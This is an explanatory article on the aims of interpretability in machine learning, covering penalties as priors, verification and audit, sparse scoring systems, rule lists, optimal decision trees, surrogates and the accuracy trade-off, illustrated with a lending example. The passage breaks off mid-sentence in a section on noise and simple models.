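# The aims of interpretability in machine learning: simplification, priors, regularisation, computational cost, verification, validation and auditing

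## What is an interpretable model, and what is interpretability for?

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs. The field has never agreed on a much more precise definition. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed papers that used the term and concluded that it referred to several distinct ideas. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined it broadly as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Agreement is difficult partly because people want interpretability for different purposes, and a model that serves one purpose well may be of little use for another.

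A learned model is a formula that turns an input into an output and contains adjustable numbers, its weights. A person chooses the form of the formula, and a training procedure sets the weights from examples. Consider a lender that wants to predict whether an applicant will repay. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models by a method called logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason, as Lipton relates. The inputs, or features, included the average age of the applicant's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Such a model multiplies each feature $x_j$ by its weight $w_j$, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of repayment:

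$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p)}}$$

The loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over past loans. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the model put the probability of repayment at 0.9, the loss on that loan is about 0.1 when the applicant repays and about 2.3 when the applicant defaults. Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on loans that the lender held back from training. It shows whether the model has learned a general pattern or only fitted the loans it was trained on.

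A deep neural network computes many layers of such sums, with far more weights. Publishing the weights does not make the network understandable. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, note that scientists who know every parameter of a network still cannot easily map the activity of its neurons to features they recognise in the data.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

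An inherently interpretable model has a structure that a person can read, so it needs no separate explanation. The usual example is a short decision tree. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to describe how a trained model behaves. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) describes one well-known method, LIME, which fits a simple model that approximates the complex one around a single input. The simple model is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is how closely it matches the complex one.

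A low-fidelity approximation of a model can do damage. COMPAS is a proprietary formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of it, found that race mattered in the approximation, and inferred that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call that inference faulty because a variable can matter in the approximation without mattering in the original. They add that how COMPAS depends on race remains unclear because outsiders cannot read the formula.

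What it takes to read a model is a further question, and Lipton separates three senses of transparency.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. For example, a linear model with only a few non-zero weights is simulatable.

A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Lipton's example is a node in a decision tree that stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This sense of interpretability is popular but fragile. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

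Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on new data. Nobody could give that guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote.

Linear models have no automatic advantage by these standards. One with thousands of features is not simulatable, and one with heavily engineered features is not decomposable. Lipton thought a compact neural network could be more transparent than either. The three senses are still in use, though their definitions have drifted somewhat. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of current interpretable models, classifies its candidates by these senses and caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. However, it defines algorithmic transparency as whether the mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny, which is a property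 of the finished model. Lipton applied the term to the learning algorithm, so "algorithmic transparency" can mean different things in different papers.

### Seven aims

People who ask for an interpretable model may be after any of the following:

- simplification: making the model small enough for a person to follow;
- prior knowledge: building in what people know about the problem before they look at the data;
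- regularisation: adding a penalty or constraint to training, so that it prefers some solutions to others that fit as well;
- computational cost: keeping down the work of training the model and of reading it;
- verification: checking that the model meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do;
- validation: checking that the model, and the specification too, suit the intended use;
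- audit: an examination by someone independent of the developer, against stated criteria and with evidence on record.

Simplification, prior knowledge and regularisation are close enough that one training problem covers them all. Rudin and colleagues write it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) \; + \; \lambda \cdot \text{Complexity}(f), \quad \text{subject to constraints on } f.$$

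Here $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models that training can choose from, and $z_i$ is one of the $n$ past loans. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily complexity counts against fit. If complexity is the number of non-zero weights and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the lending model should include a feature only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01. The lender can set $\lambda$ by trying several values on held-back data, or can decide directly how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model.

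Constraints can encode prior knowledge. For example, the lender might require that an extra late payment never raise the score. Rudin and colleagues also mention laws of physics, preferences among variables, and models that split into separate parts, and they count the choice of $\mathcal{F}$ itself (a decision tree, say) as a constraint. The complexity term depends on the field. It nearly always includes sparsity (few non-zero weights, features or rules) for tabular data, but generally not for photographs, because a classifier that looks at only a few pixels is no easier to understand. Solving the problem does not guarantee a usable model, and Rudin and colleagues claim only that well-designed constraints generally help.

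### Why a penalty is also a prior

A prior is what someone assumes about the model or the world before seeing the data. In Bayesian statistics it takes the form of a probability distribution $p(w)$ over the weights. Bayes' rule combines it with the data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w).$$

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(w \mid D) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w) + \text{constant}.$$

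The first term on the right is the loss from the lending example, summed over all loans, and the second is a penalty on the weights. So the most probable weights, given the data, are those that minimise the loss plus the penalty.

If each weight has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$, the negative logarithm of the prior is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$ plus a constant. The first term is the penalty in ridge regression, the standard way to keep a linear model from fitting noise. With $\lambda = 4$, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 and gives any one weight about a 95% probability of lying between −1 and 1. A flat prior adds no penalty and so gives ordinary least squares, as *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) explains. According to *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017), the lasso, which penalises the absolute values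 of the weights, corresponds to a sharply peaked double-exponential prior. A hard constraint also corresponds to a prior, one that gives the forbidden models zero probability and therefore an infinite penalty.

Reading a penalty as a prior makes its assumptions explicit. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) points out that ridge regression assumes every weight is centred at zero before we see the data. In the lending model, this means treating late payments as equally likely to be a good sign or a bad one, though a loan officer would expect them to be bad. We can instead shrink each weight towards a better guess $g_j$ with the penalty $(w_j - g_j)^2$, which *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors* (2017) interprets as a Gaussian prior with mean $g_j$. This penalty can move a weight further from zero if the guess is further from zero than the estimate from the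 data alone.

Researchers move freely between the two forms. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, describe the falling rule list, a medical classifier in which each if-then rule carries a lower risk than the one before. Its inventors built this order into the prior. A later version dropped the strict requirement and penalised breaks in the order instead, which probably copes better with noisy data.

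Still, a penalty and a prior give different results in practice. A penalised fit returns a single set of weights, the peak of the posterior distribution $p(w \mid D)$, while a Bayesian analysis keeps the whole distribution, which also measures uncertainty. The difference is large for the lasso. The peak sets many weights to exactly zero, which is why the lasso appeals to people who want short models. A full Bayesian analysis would report the mean or median of the posterior, and *A Bayesian Lasso based Sparse Learning Model* (2019) points out that the resulting model is not sparse. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) proves results under which the full posterior from the lasso's prior is "a useless object". The lasso's short list of features therefore comes from the optimisation, and the prior belief that the penalty is said to express would not produce one by itself.

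The equivalence between a penalty and a prior is algebraically sound, but it is a poor guide to what a model's builders thought about the world. Most practitioners tune $\lambda$ on the data, and then, as *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors* observes, the implied prior depends on the data too, so it no longer describes what anyone assumed beforehand. A person can also use a penalty without holding the matching belief. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) argues that a penalised fit can coincide with the posterior mean under a quite different prior, so an observer cannot infer the modeller's assumptions from the penalty.

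### Cost, for the machine and for the reader

The computation required limits how much of this anyone can do. Rudin and colleagues warn that the training problem can be hard to solve, depending on the constraints and the family of models. For example, when training counts non-zero weights, 30 candidate features give $2^{30}$, or just over a billion, possible subsets, and an exact method has to rule out all but the best without fitting each one.

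Reading a model also takes time, and Lipton's word "reasonable" could apply to the time needed to follow one prediction or to check the whole model. A decision tree in which every applicant answers ten yes-or-no questions can contain 1,023 different questions and 1,024 endpoints. A refused applicant could follow their own case through it in ten steps, but an auditor would have to check the whole tree.

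### Three questions about one lending model

Verification, validation and audit are easily confused, and people use the terms differently. Allen and colleagues, for instance, use "model validation" to mean checking that a model makes sense to someone who knows the subject. The lending model helps to distinguish the three.

Verification means checking whether a model meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires that, of two applicants alike in everything else, the one with more late payments never gets the higher score. If a logistic regression uses the number of late payments as a single feature, we can check this for every possible applicant by looking at the sign of that feature's weight, but a neural network has no equivalent weight.

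Validation means checking whether the model is suitable for granting loans to the people who will actually apply. The model can pass verification and still fail validation. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which raises their score without making them more able to repay. The model would still meet its specification, but the specification would be at fault because it relies on a number that applicants can change at will.

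In an audit, someone independent of the lender tries to verify the lender's claims about the model against criteria fixed in advance, which might come from a law against discrimination in lending. A sound model can fail an audit because nobody recorded which version was in use or what tests it had passed.

### Who wants which

These aims usually belong to different people. In September 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification, TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). Its final draft, from March of that year, lists the stakeholders: users, developers, providers of products and services, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, the subjects of the system, and authorities such as policy makers and regulators. ISO/IEC also give typical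 goals for some of them. Developers want to find and fix bugs, users want to decide how far to rely on the system, and service providers want to show that they comply with the law. Policy makers need to know what explanation methods can and cannot do.

In the lending case, the developer would care most about simplification and verification, and the loan officer about validation. The bank has to pass the audit. The applicant, whom the standard would call a subject, has little use for any of the seven aims as such and mostly wants to know why the application was rejected.

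Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, offer three criteria for judging whether an interpretation serves such a person. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. They want more than good average accuracy, since errors may be concentrated in one group of people. Descriptive accuracy, which is the same as fidelity, is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different account of the same genomics model, and all four accounts can be correct.

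Murdoch and colleagues say that predictive and descriptive accuracy often conflict, because a simple model is easier to describe faithfully but may predict complex data less well than a complicated one. Rudin and colleagues deny that there is a general trade-off. Either way, how much each kind of accuracy matters depends on the purpose. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that descriptive accuracy can matter more when someone is checking a model for fairness. An auditor is arguably worse off with an unfaithful explanation that makes the model look good than with no explanation.

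### Does any of this need interpretability?

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want it only as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. Such goals can often be met in other ways, and in her view, people who insist on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem. For example, a lender worried about discrimination can compare approval and default rates across groups without examining the model's weights.

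She also questions whether the usual explanations would give people what they want from them. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked to justify an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The description may be true without giving a reason for the answer. ISO/IEC make a similar distinction. They define a justification as information sufficient for choosing a decision, whether or not it played any part in how the system reached that decision.

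The best answer to Krishnan appeared three years before her paper, when Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness. If a goal cannot be written down in full, nobody can optimise for it or test against it directly. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which one can measure and reason about. One of their examples is safety, where no one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Another is fairness, which may be too abstract to encode fully and may involve biases that nobody thought of beforehand. A third is a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. The comparison of approval rates illustrates the fairness problem, because it detects discrimination only against the groups that the lender thought to compare.

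The two positions are closer than they look. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that some systems, such as postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, because errors do little harm or because long use has proved the systems. They also grant that research on fairness and privacy flourished without interpretability once people had formal definitions. They call explanation one way of making the gaps visible, without claiming it is the only one. Krishnan says that she has not made a decisive case for giving up the concept.

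Others have replied to her more directly. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, find her claim about alternative solutions compelling but do not see it as a reason to stop trying to define the term. Beisbart and Räz think she moves too quickly, since interpretability could be an all-purpose means, like money, which is worth having even though we can describe each thing we buy with it separately. The analogy depends on evidence that one interpretable model serves many ends at once, and Lipton's three senses give some reason to doubt this.

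Her objection is stronger for some of the seven aims than for others. A penalty can improve predictions even if no one looks at the weights, so regularisation hardly needs interpretability to justify it. Verification starts from a written specification, and any method that proves the model meets it is enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument is strongest for validation, because the person validating a model is looking for whatever the specification left out.

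## How is a model simplified so that a person can follow it?

A developer can train a simple model directly on the data, or train a complex model and then fit a simple surrogate that imitates it. The results can look the same, for example a decision tree with six endpoints. But a directly trained tree makes the decisions itself, while a surrogate tree describes the complex model's decisions.

### Points that add up

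In a scoring system, the user adds up a few whole numbers and looks up the total in a table. Such scores are nearly a century old, and panels of experts have often chosen the points by hand. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present a method called RiskSLIM that learns the points from data. With neurologists at Massachusetts General Hospital, they used it to predict which intensive-care patients would have a seizure in the next 24 hours. They had 5,427 recordings of brain activity from 41 hospitals and 87 candidate inputs. The resulting score, called 2HELPS2B, uses six:

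| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any listed pattern with a frequency above 2 Hz | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Any of three particular patterns (LPD, LRDA or BIPD) | 1 |
| A pattern overlaid with fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A total of 0 means a risk below 5%. Totals of 1 to 5 mean risks of 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%, and anything higher means a risk of more than 95%. These figures come from the lending model's formula, with the points as weights and $w_0 = -3$, so a total of 3 gives exactly 50%. A doctor can work out a patient's risk without a computer and can see what each finding added.

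RiskSLIM minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on the number of non-zero weights, and restricts each feature's weight to a small whole number, typically between −5 and 5.

The traditional shortcut is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers, which turns any weight between −0.5 and 0.5 into zero. When Ustun and Rudin tried this on data about a bank's telemarketing calls, rounding removed every feature, so the model gave every client the same 11.9% chance of opening an account. Scaling the weights up before rounding keeps more features but distorts the probabilities. On data about released prisoners, it pushed the predicted risks of rearrest towards the extremes.

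RiskSLIM also reports how far its score could be from the best one that the constraints allow. If that gap is zero and the score still predicts badly, the developer knows that the constraints are too strict and a better search would not help.

Researchers are still testing the seizure score. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied it to 670 routine recordings, whereas the original data came from continuous monitoring. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* relates it to outcomes it was not trained to predict, including death in hospital. A score this simple is easy to use in new settings, but each new use needs its own validation.

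### Rules in order

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a case decides it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built a program called CORELS that finds such lists. They ran it on the data that ProPublica had collected about COMPAS, to predict who would be rearrested within two years. One list reads, in full:

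1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

These rules predict that a 19-year-old man with no record will be rearrested and that a 30-year-old with three prior offences will not. A defence lawyer could object to that, or to the use of sex in the first rule, after reading the rules for a minute. Outsiders cannot examine COMPAS in this way. However, the list only makes predictions, and Angelino and colleagues warn against using such models to make policy, because they are not causal and do not account for how serious each kind of error is.

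CORELS finds a rule list that minimises the error rate plus a penalty for length, and it certifies that no other list does better on this measure. The certificate covers only lists built from a set of candidate rules prepared in advance, and it applies only to the training data.

Rule lists also become harder to read as they grow, because each rule applies only to people who matched none of the earlier rules. To understand the twelfth rule, a reader has to keep the first eleven in mind.

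### The best small tree

A rule list is a decision tree that branches on one side only. A general tree can have further questions on both sides, and each path ends in a leaf, where the tree makes its prediction. Since the 1980s, most programs have built trees greedily, choosing the question that looks best at the top, then the next best below it, and never going back to repair a bad choice. Such a tree can be larger than it needs to be. On a classic test problem, Rudin and colleagues show a greedy tree with 16 leaves and an optimised tree that has 9 and is more accurate.

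The optimised tree comes from GOSDT, a program that Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. It looks for the tree $d$ that minimises

$$R(d) = \text{error}(d) + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of leaves in } d).$$

Suppose a lender is choosing between a tree with 4 leaves that is wrong on 10% of past loans and a tree with 12 leaves that is wrong on 8%. If the lender adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per leaf to the error rate, the totals are $0.10 + 4\lambda$ and $0.08 + 12\lambda$. The smaller tree has the lower total when $0.02 < 8\lambda$, or $\lambda > 0.0025$. This threshold is the average reduction in error per extra leaf, since eight extra leaves remove two percentage points of error, or a quarter of a point each. With 10,000 past loans, a $\lambda$ of 0.0025 means that the extra leaves have to prevent at least 25 mistakes each,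 on average.

There are too many possible trees to try them all, so GOSDT proves that large groups of them cannot contain the best one. It does this by calculating a lower bound for each group, a total that no tree in the group can go below. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.005 and the best tree so far is the one with 4 leaves, whose total is 0.12.

- A tree with 24 leaves would cost $24 \times 0.005 = 0.12$ even if it made no mistakes. No tree of that size or larger can do better, so the search can ignore them all.
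- Suppose the search is considering a partly grown tree with three leaves. It has decided to leave two of them as they are, and those two misclassify 11% of all loans. At best, further questions under the third leaf would sort its loans perfectly. The total would still be at least $0.11 + 3 \times 0.005 = 0.125$, so GOSDT discards this tree and every tree that could grow from it.
- Some applicants give identical answers to every question, yet one repays and another defaults. No tree can tell them apart. Suppose a leaf makes 500 mistakes on the 10,000 loans and at least 480 of them are unavoidable for this reason. Splitting the leaf could save at most 20 mistakes, or 0.002, which is less than the 0.005 that another leaf costs. GOSDT therefore leaves it alone.

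The program also saves work when different sequences of questions lead to the same group of applicants. If asking about late payments and then debt leaves the same people as asking in the opposite order, the program solves that part of the problem once. The search ends when the lower bound equals the total for the best tree found. If the user stops the search early, GOSDT reports the remaining gap between the two, which a greedy program cannot do. GOSDT works best with a small or moderate number of features.

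The person reading the tree sees only a short series of questions. The search is useful because it makes the tree no larger than its accuracy justifies at the chosen $\lambda$.

A small model also leaves much less room for typing errors. Rudin and colleagues contrast COMPAS, which can require more than 130 inputs, with a model that has 5 typed inputs. But they do not assume that the smallest model is the clearest, and they cite earlier work suggesting that people resist very simple explanations of complicated matters. For loans, they suggest feeding the results of several small models into a final model. One small model might cover the length of the credit history and another past defaults.

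### Curves and formulas

Trees and rules divide people at sharp thresholds, which can be a poor fit for quantities such as debt or age. A generalised additive model (GAM) instead replaces each weight in the lending formula with a curve. An explainable boosting machine is a GAM that can also include a few pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j,k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

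The left-hand side is the log-odds of repayment, which is zero when the probability is 50%. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, and each $f_{jk}$ is a surface for a pair. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) published the first implementation in *InterpretML*, a free software package.

*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes how the program learns the curves in rounds. In each round, it takes the features one at a time and fits a very small tree to each, to correct part of the error that remains. It runs for as many as ten thousand rounds. Each correction is small, so the order of the features hardly matters. The trees for each feature add up to a single curve.

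The reader sees a graph for each feature and a heat map for each pair. The graph for the debt ratio might be flat up to 30% and then fall steeply. The model scores each applicant with a sum that anyone can check. Suppose an applicant starts from a baseline of 2.0, loses 1.1 for late payments and 0.4 for debt, and gains 0.3 for old accounts. The total is 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% probability of repayment.

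In Lipton's terms, such a model is decomposable, since every part has a meaning, but with forty graphs it is hardly simulatable. It can also be hard to tell whether a bump in a curve is a real effect or noise because, as *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) notes, nobody knows how the results of most methods of this type behave as the data grow.

Symbolic regression goes further and searches for the shape of the formula itself. The developer supplies building blocks such as addition, multiplication, powers and logarithms. A typical program keeps a population of candidate formulas, alters and recombines the better ones, and judges each by its error and its length. Given the planets' distances from the Sun, $a$, and their orbital periods, $T$, in units of the Earth's distance and year, it could find

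$$T = a^{1.5},$$

which is Kepler's third law. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the formula gives it a year of 1.88 Earth years, which is correct. The program usually returns a list with the best formula of each length, and a person decides where extra length stops being worthwhile. A short formula is easy to copy down and to study with algebra. It need not be a law of nature, though, since several formulas may fit the same data almost equally well and disagree outside its range.

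### Imitating a complex model

To build a surrogate, a developer runs the complex model on many inputs, records its outputs, and trains a simple model to predict those outputs rather than real-world outcomes. The simple model can be any of those described above. For example, *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses explainable boosting machines to turn a control policy into a readable form. It warns that even an accurate and transparent model may give explanations that an expert cannot justify.

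For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity is usually the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original agree. A surrogate with 90% fidelity on 10,000 loan applications gives the same answer as the original on 9,000 of them. The percentage alone doesn't identify the 1,000 applications on which they differ or explain why they differ.

Overall fidelity does not show where the 1,000 disagreements are. Suppose the original model approves 90% of applicants. A surrogate that approves everybody then has 90% fidelity but explains nothing. It is also wrong about every refusal, and the people who were refused are the most likely to ask for an explanation. A developer should therefore report fidelity separately for approvals and refusals, and compare it with the fidelity of such a trivial surrogate.

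Agreement also doesn't show that the two models use the same features. If people with short credit histories are mostly young, a surrogate can use age to imitate a model that looks only at credit history. ProPublica's inference about race and COMPAS had this problem. The surrogate may also respond differently from the original model when an input changes. If an applicant follows the surrogate's advice and pays off a debt, the original model's answer may stay the same. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, argue that a simplification has to preserve the relationships that matter for its intended use. By that standard, a surrogate that gives advice needs testing on changed applications as well as past ones.

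Fidelity is also different from accuracy. If the original is right about 90% of loans and the surrogate agrees with it on 90%, the surrogate could be right about 80% to 100% of them, depending on how many of the disagreements are on loans the original got wrong.

Rudin and colleagues object to using surrogates for important decisions. They argue that if explanations are sometimes wrong, a person who sees a strange one cannot tell whether the complex model made a mistake or the explanation misdescribed a sound decision. The user then has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. A surrogate that always matched the complex model would avoid this problem, but then the lender could use it instead of the complex model. They add that a plausible explanation can lend authority to an unnecessary model.

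This argument is strong when someone has to rely on the explanation of a single decision, because a refused applicant usually cannot query the original model to check whether the surrogate describes it correctly. It is weaker when a developer uses the surrogate to generate hypotheses. If a surrogate tree suggests that a model penalises a certain postcode, the developer can change the postcode in a thousand applications and see whether the original model's decisions change. The surrogate only has to be right often enough to make the checks worthwhile. The argument also no longer applies if the lender replaces the original model with the surrogate, because the surrogate then has to be accurate on real loans, whether or not it matches the old model.

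### Do people understand simple models?

Most of these methods rest on the assumption that a shorter model is easier to understand. Zhu and colleagues note that a person may find an explanation clear without understanding it, and that it takes experiments to find out whether they do.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote sets of rules by hand about the food preferences or medical treatments of fictional aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a given recommendation, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter the answer. The researchers ran three experiments with recipes and three with medicines, and recruited 150 people online for each. They kept only the 367 of 900 participants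 who passed a set of practice questions.

The experiments varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same condition appeared. The table gives the average number of seconds that each addition added to a correct answer:

| Addition | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in a rule's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
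| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A new concept therefore added about as much time as five or six extra lines. This effect was statistically significant in both settings, but repetition had no significant effect in either. The evidence on length is inconsistent, because the paper's text reports a significant effect only for recipes, while the p-values it lists are much smaller for medicines.

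To the researchers' surprise, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out within a long line than when the rules named it and defined it separately. The researchers suggest that readers may have to look in two places when a concept is named. This may be a problem for the proposal to split a loan model into several small ones, although a loan officer already knows what a credit history is, while these participants were meeting each concept for the first time.

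Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty led to extra time instead of mistakes. Participants did make more mistakes when they had to say what a change would do, which is the type of question a refused applicant is likely to ask.

Designers of rule-based models have often tried to reduce overlap between rules, and these results suggest that the training penalty should put more weight on length and new concepts. But the participants were a select group, because more than half of those recruited had dropped out of the analysis. The rules were also correct by construction, so the study could not show whether people notice when a model is wrong.

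*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, after rounding, the same predictions for nearly all of them, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

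In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced twelve apartments. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, as expected, but they followed them no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better, on average, to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

The last two apartments tested whether people would correct the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

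The researchers suspected that the weights were distracting people from the apartment. Participants may also have stayed close to the model's price because they had just worked it out. Two further experiments support this account. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and those who then saw the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the price when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

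These experiments tested one kind of model on one task, using members of the public with no special training. A professional valuer might well notice the bathrooms. But the results show that people can follow a model's arithmetic and still miss its mistakes, which is a problem for anyone who publishes a model's weights as a safeguard.

Transparency did help the researchers, who knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had read its weights and seen how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. They had time to study the model on its own and look for cases where it would fail, while the participants had to price one apartment after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks to see them.

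## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, who helped invent the standard greedy decision tree, wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Many practitioners share his view. According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), they hesitate to give up the accuracy of black boxes (models too complex to read) and prefer to explain them afterwards. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman was wrong about most tabular data. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) still call the trade-off contentious in *Improving Explanations*.

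### Fit and accuracy

The argument for a trade-off is short. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models that training could choose from, $\mathcal{G}$ the readable ones among them, and $\hat L(f)$ the average loss of a model $f$ on the training data. Every model in $\mathcal{G}$ also belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, so

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{G}} \hat L(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \hat L(f).$$

If a lender insists on a readable model, the best available fit may stay the same or get worse, but it cannot improve.

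This is correct, but the lender cares about new applicants. Suppose that 80% of applicants repay and that nothing in the lender's records helps predict which ones will. One model memorises every past loan, finds the past applicant most similar to each new one, and predicts the same outcome. It makes no mistakes on past loans, but on new loans it is wrong whenever the two outcomes differ, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A model that predicts repayment for everybody is wrong on 20% of both past and new loans, so it is more accurate on new applicants even though it fits the past loans less well.

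The inequality would still hold if $\hat L$ were replaced with the average loss over all future applicants, since no readable model can beat the best model of any kind. But training cannot identify that best model. It selects the model that does best on a limited sample, and when there are more models to choose from, more of them do well by luck. Luck matters less when the lender has more data or the outcomes are less random, and the inequality is then a better guide to accuracy.

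### Many models that fit about equally well

Rudin's reply starts from something Breiman noticed himself. Very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set as every model in a family whose loss is within a margin $\theta$ of the best:

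$$R(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \},$$

where $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest training loss. If the best loan model is wrong about 20% of past loans and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong about 21% or fewer. When the set is large and varied, there is a good chance that at least one of its members is simple.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), described such a case in a published comment on Breiman's paper. His models with 27 to 36 features all did equally well on test data, and a plain scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it was the norm.

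A large set of good models does not have to contain a simple one, so the reply also requires that simple functions can come close to complicated ones. Rudin pictures the good models as a ball of functions around a wiggly curve. A tiny ball may contain only wiggly curves, but a big enough one also includes smoother curves, and the smoothest of them may be lower-degree polynomials.

### Why noise helps simple models

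Outcomes are noisy when they can differ between people with identical records. Whether someone commits a crime within two years of release depends partly on whether they find a job, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. Semenova and colleagues explain in four steps how this kind of noise leads to simple models.

First, noise makes the measured loss more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and random events then reverse 20% of the outcomes. Its error rate rises to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, its variance at error rate $e$ is $e(1-e)$, so the variance rises from 0.048 to 0.177.

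A more variable loss makes the training data a less reliable guide to new cases. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every good model $f$ satisfies

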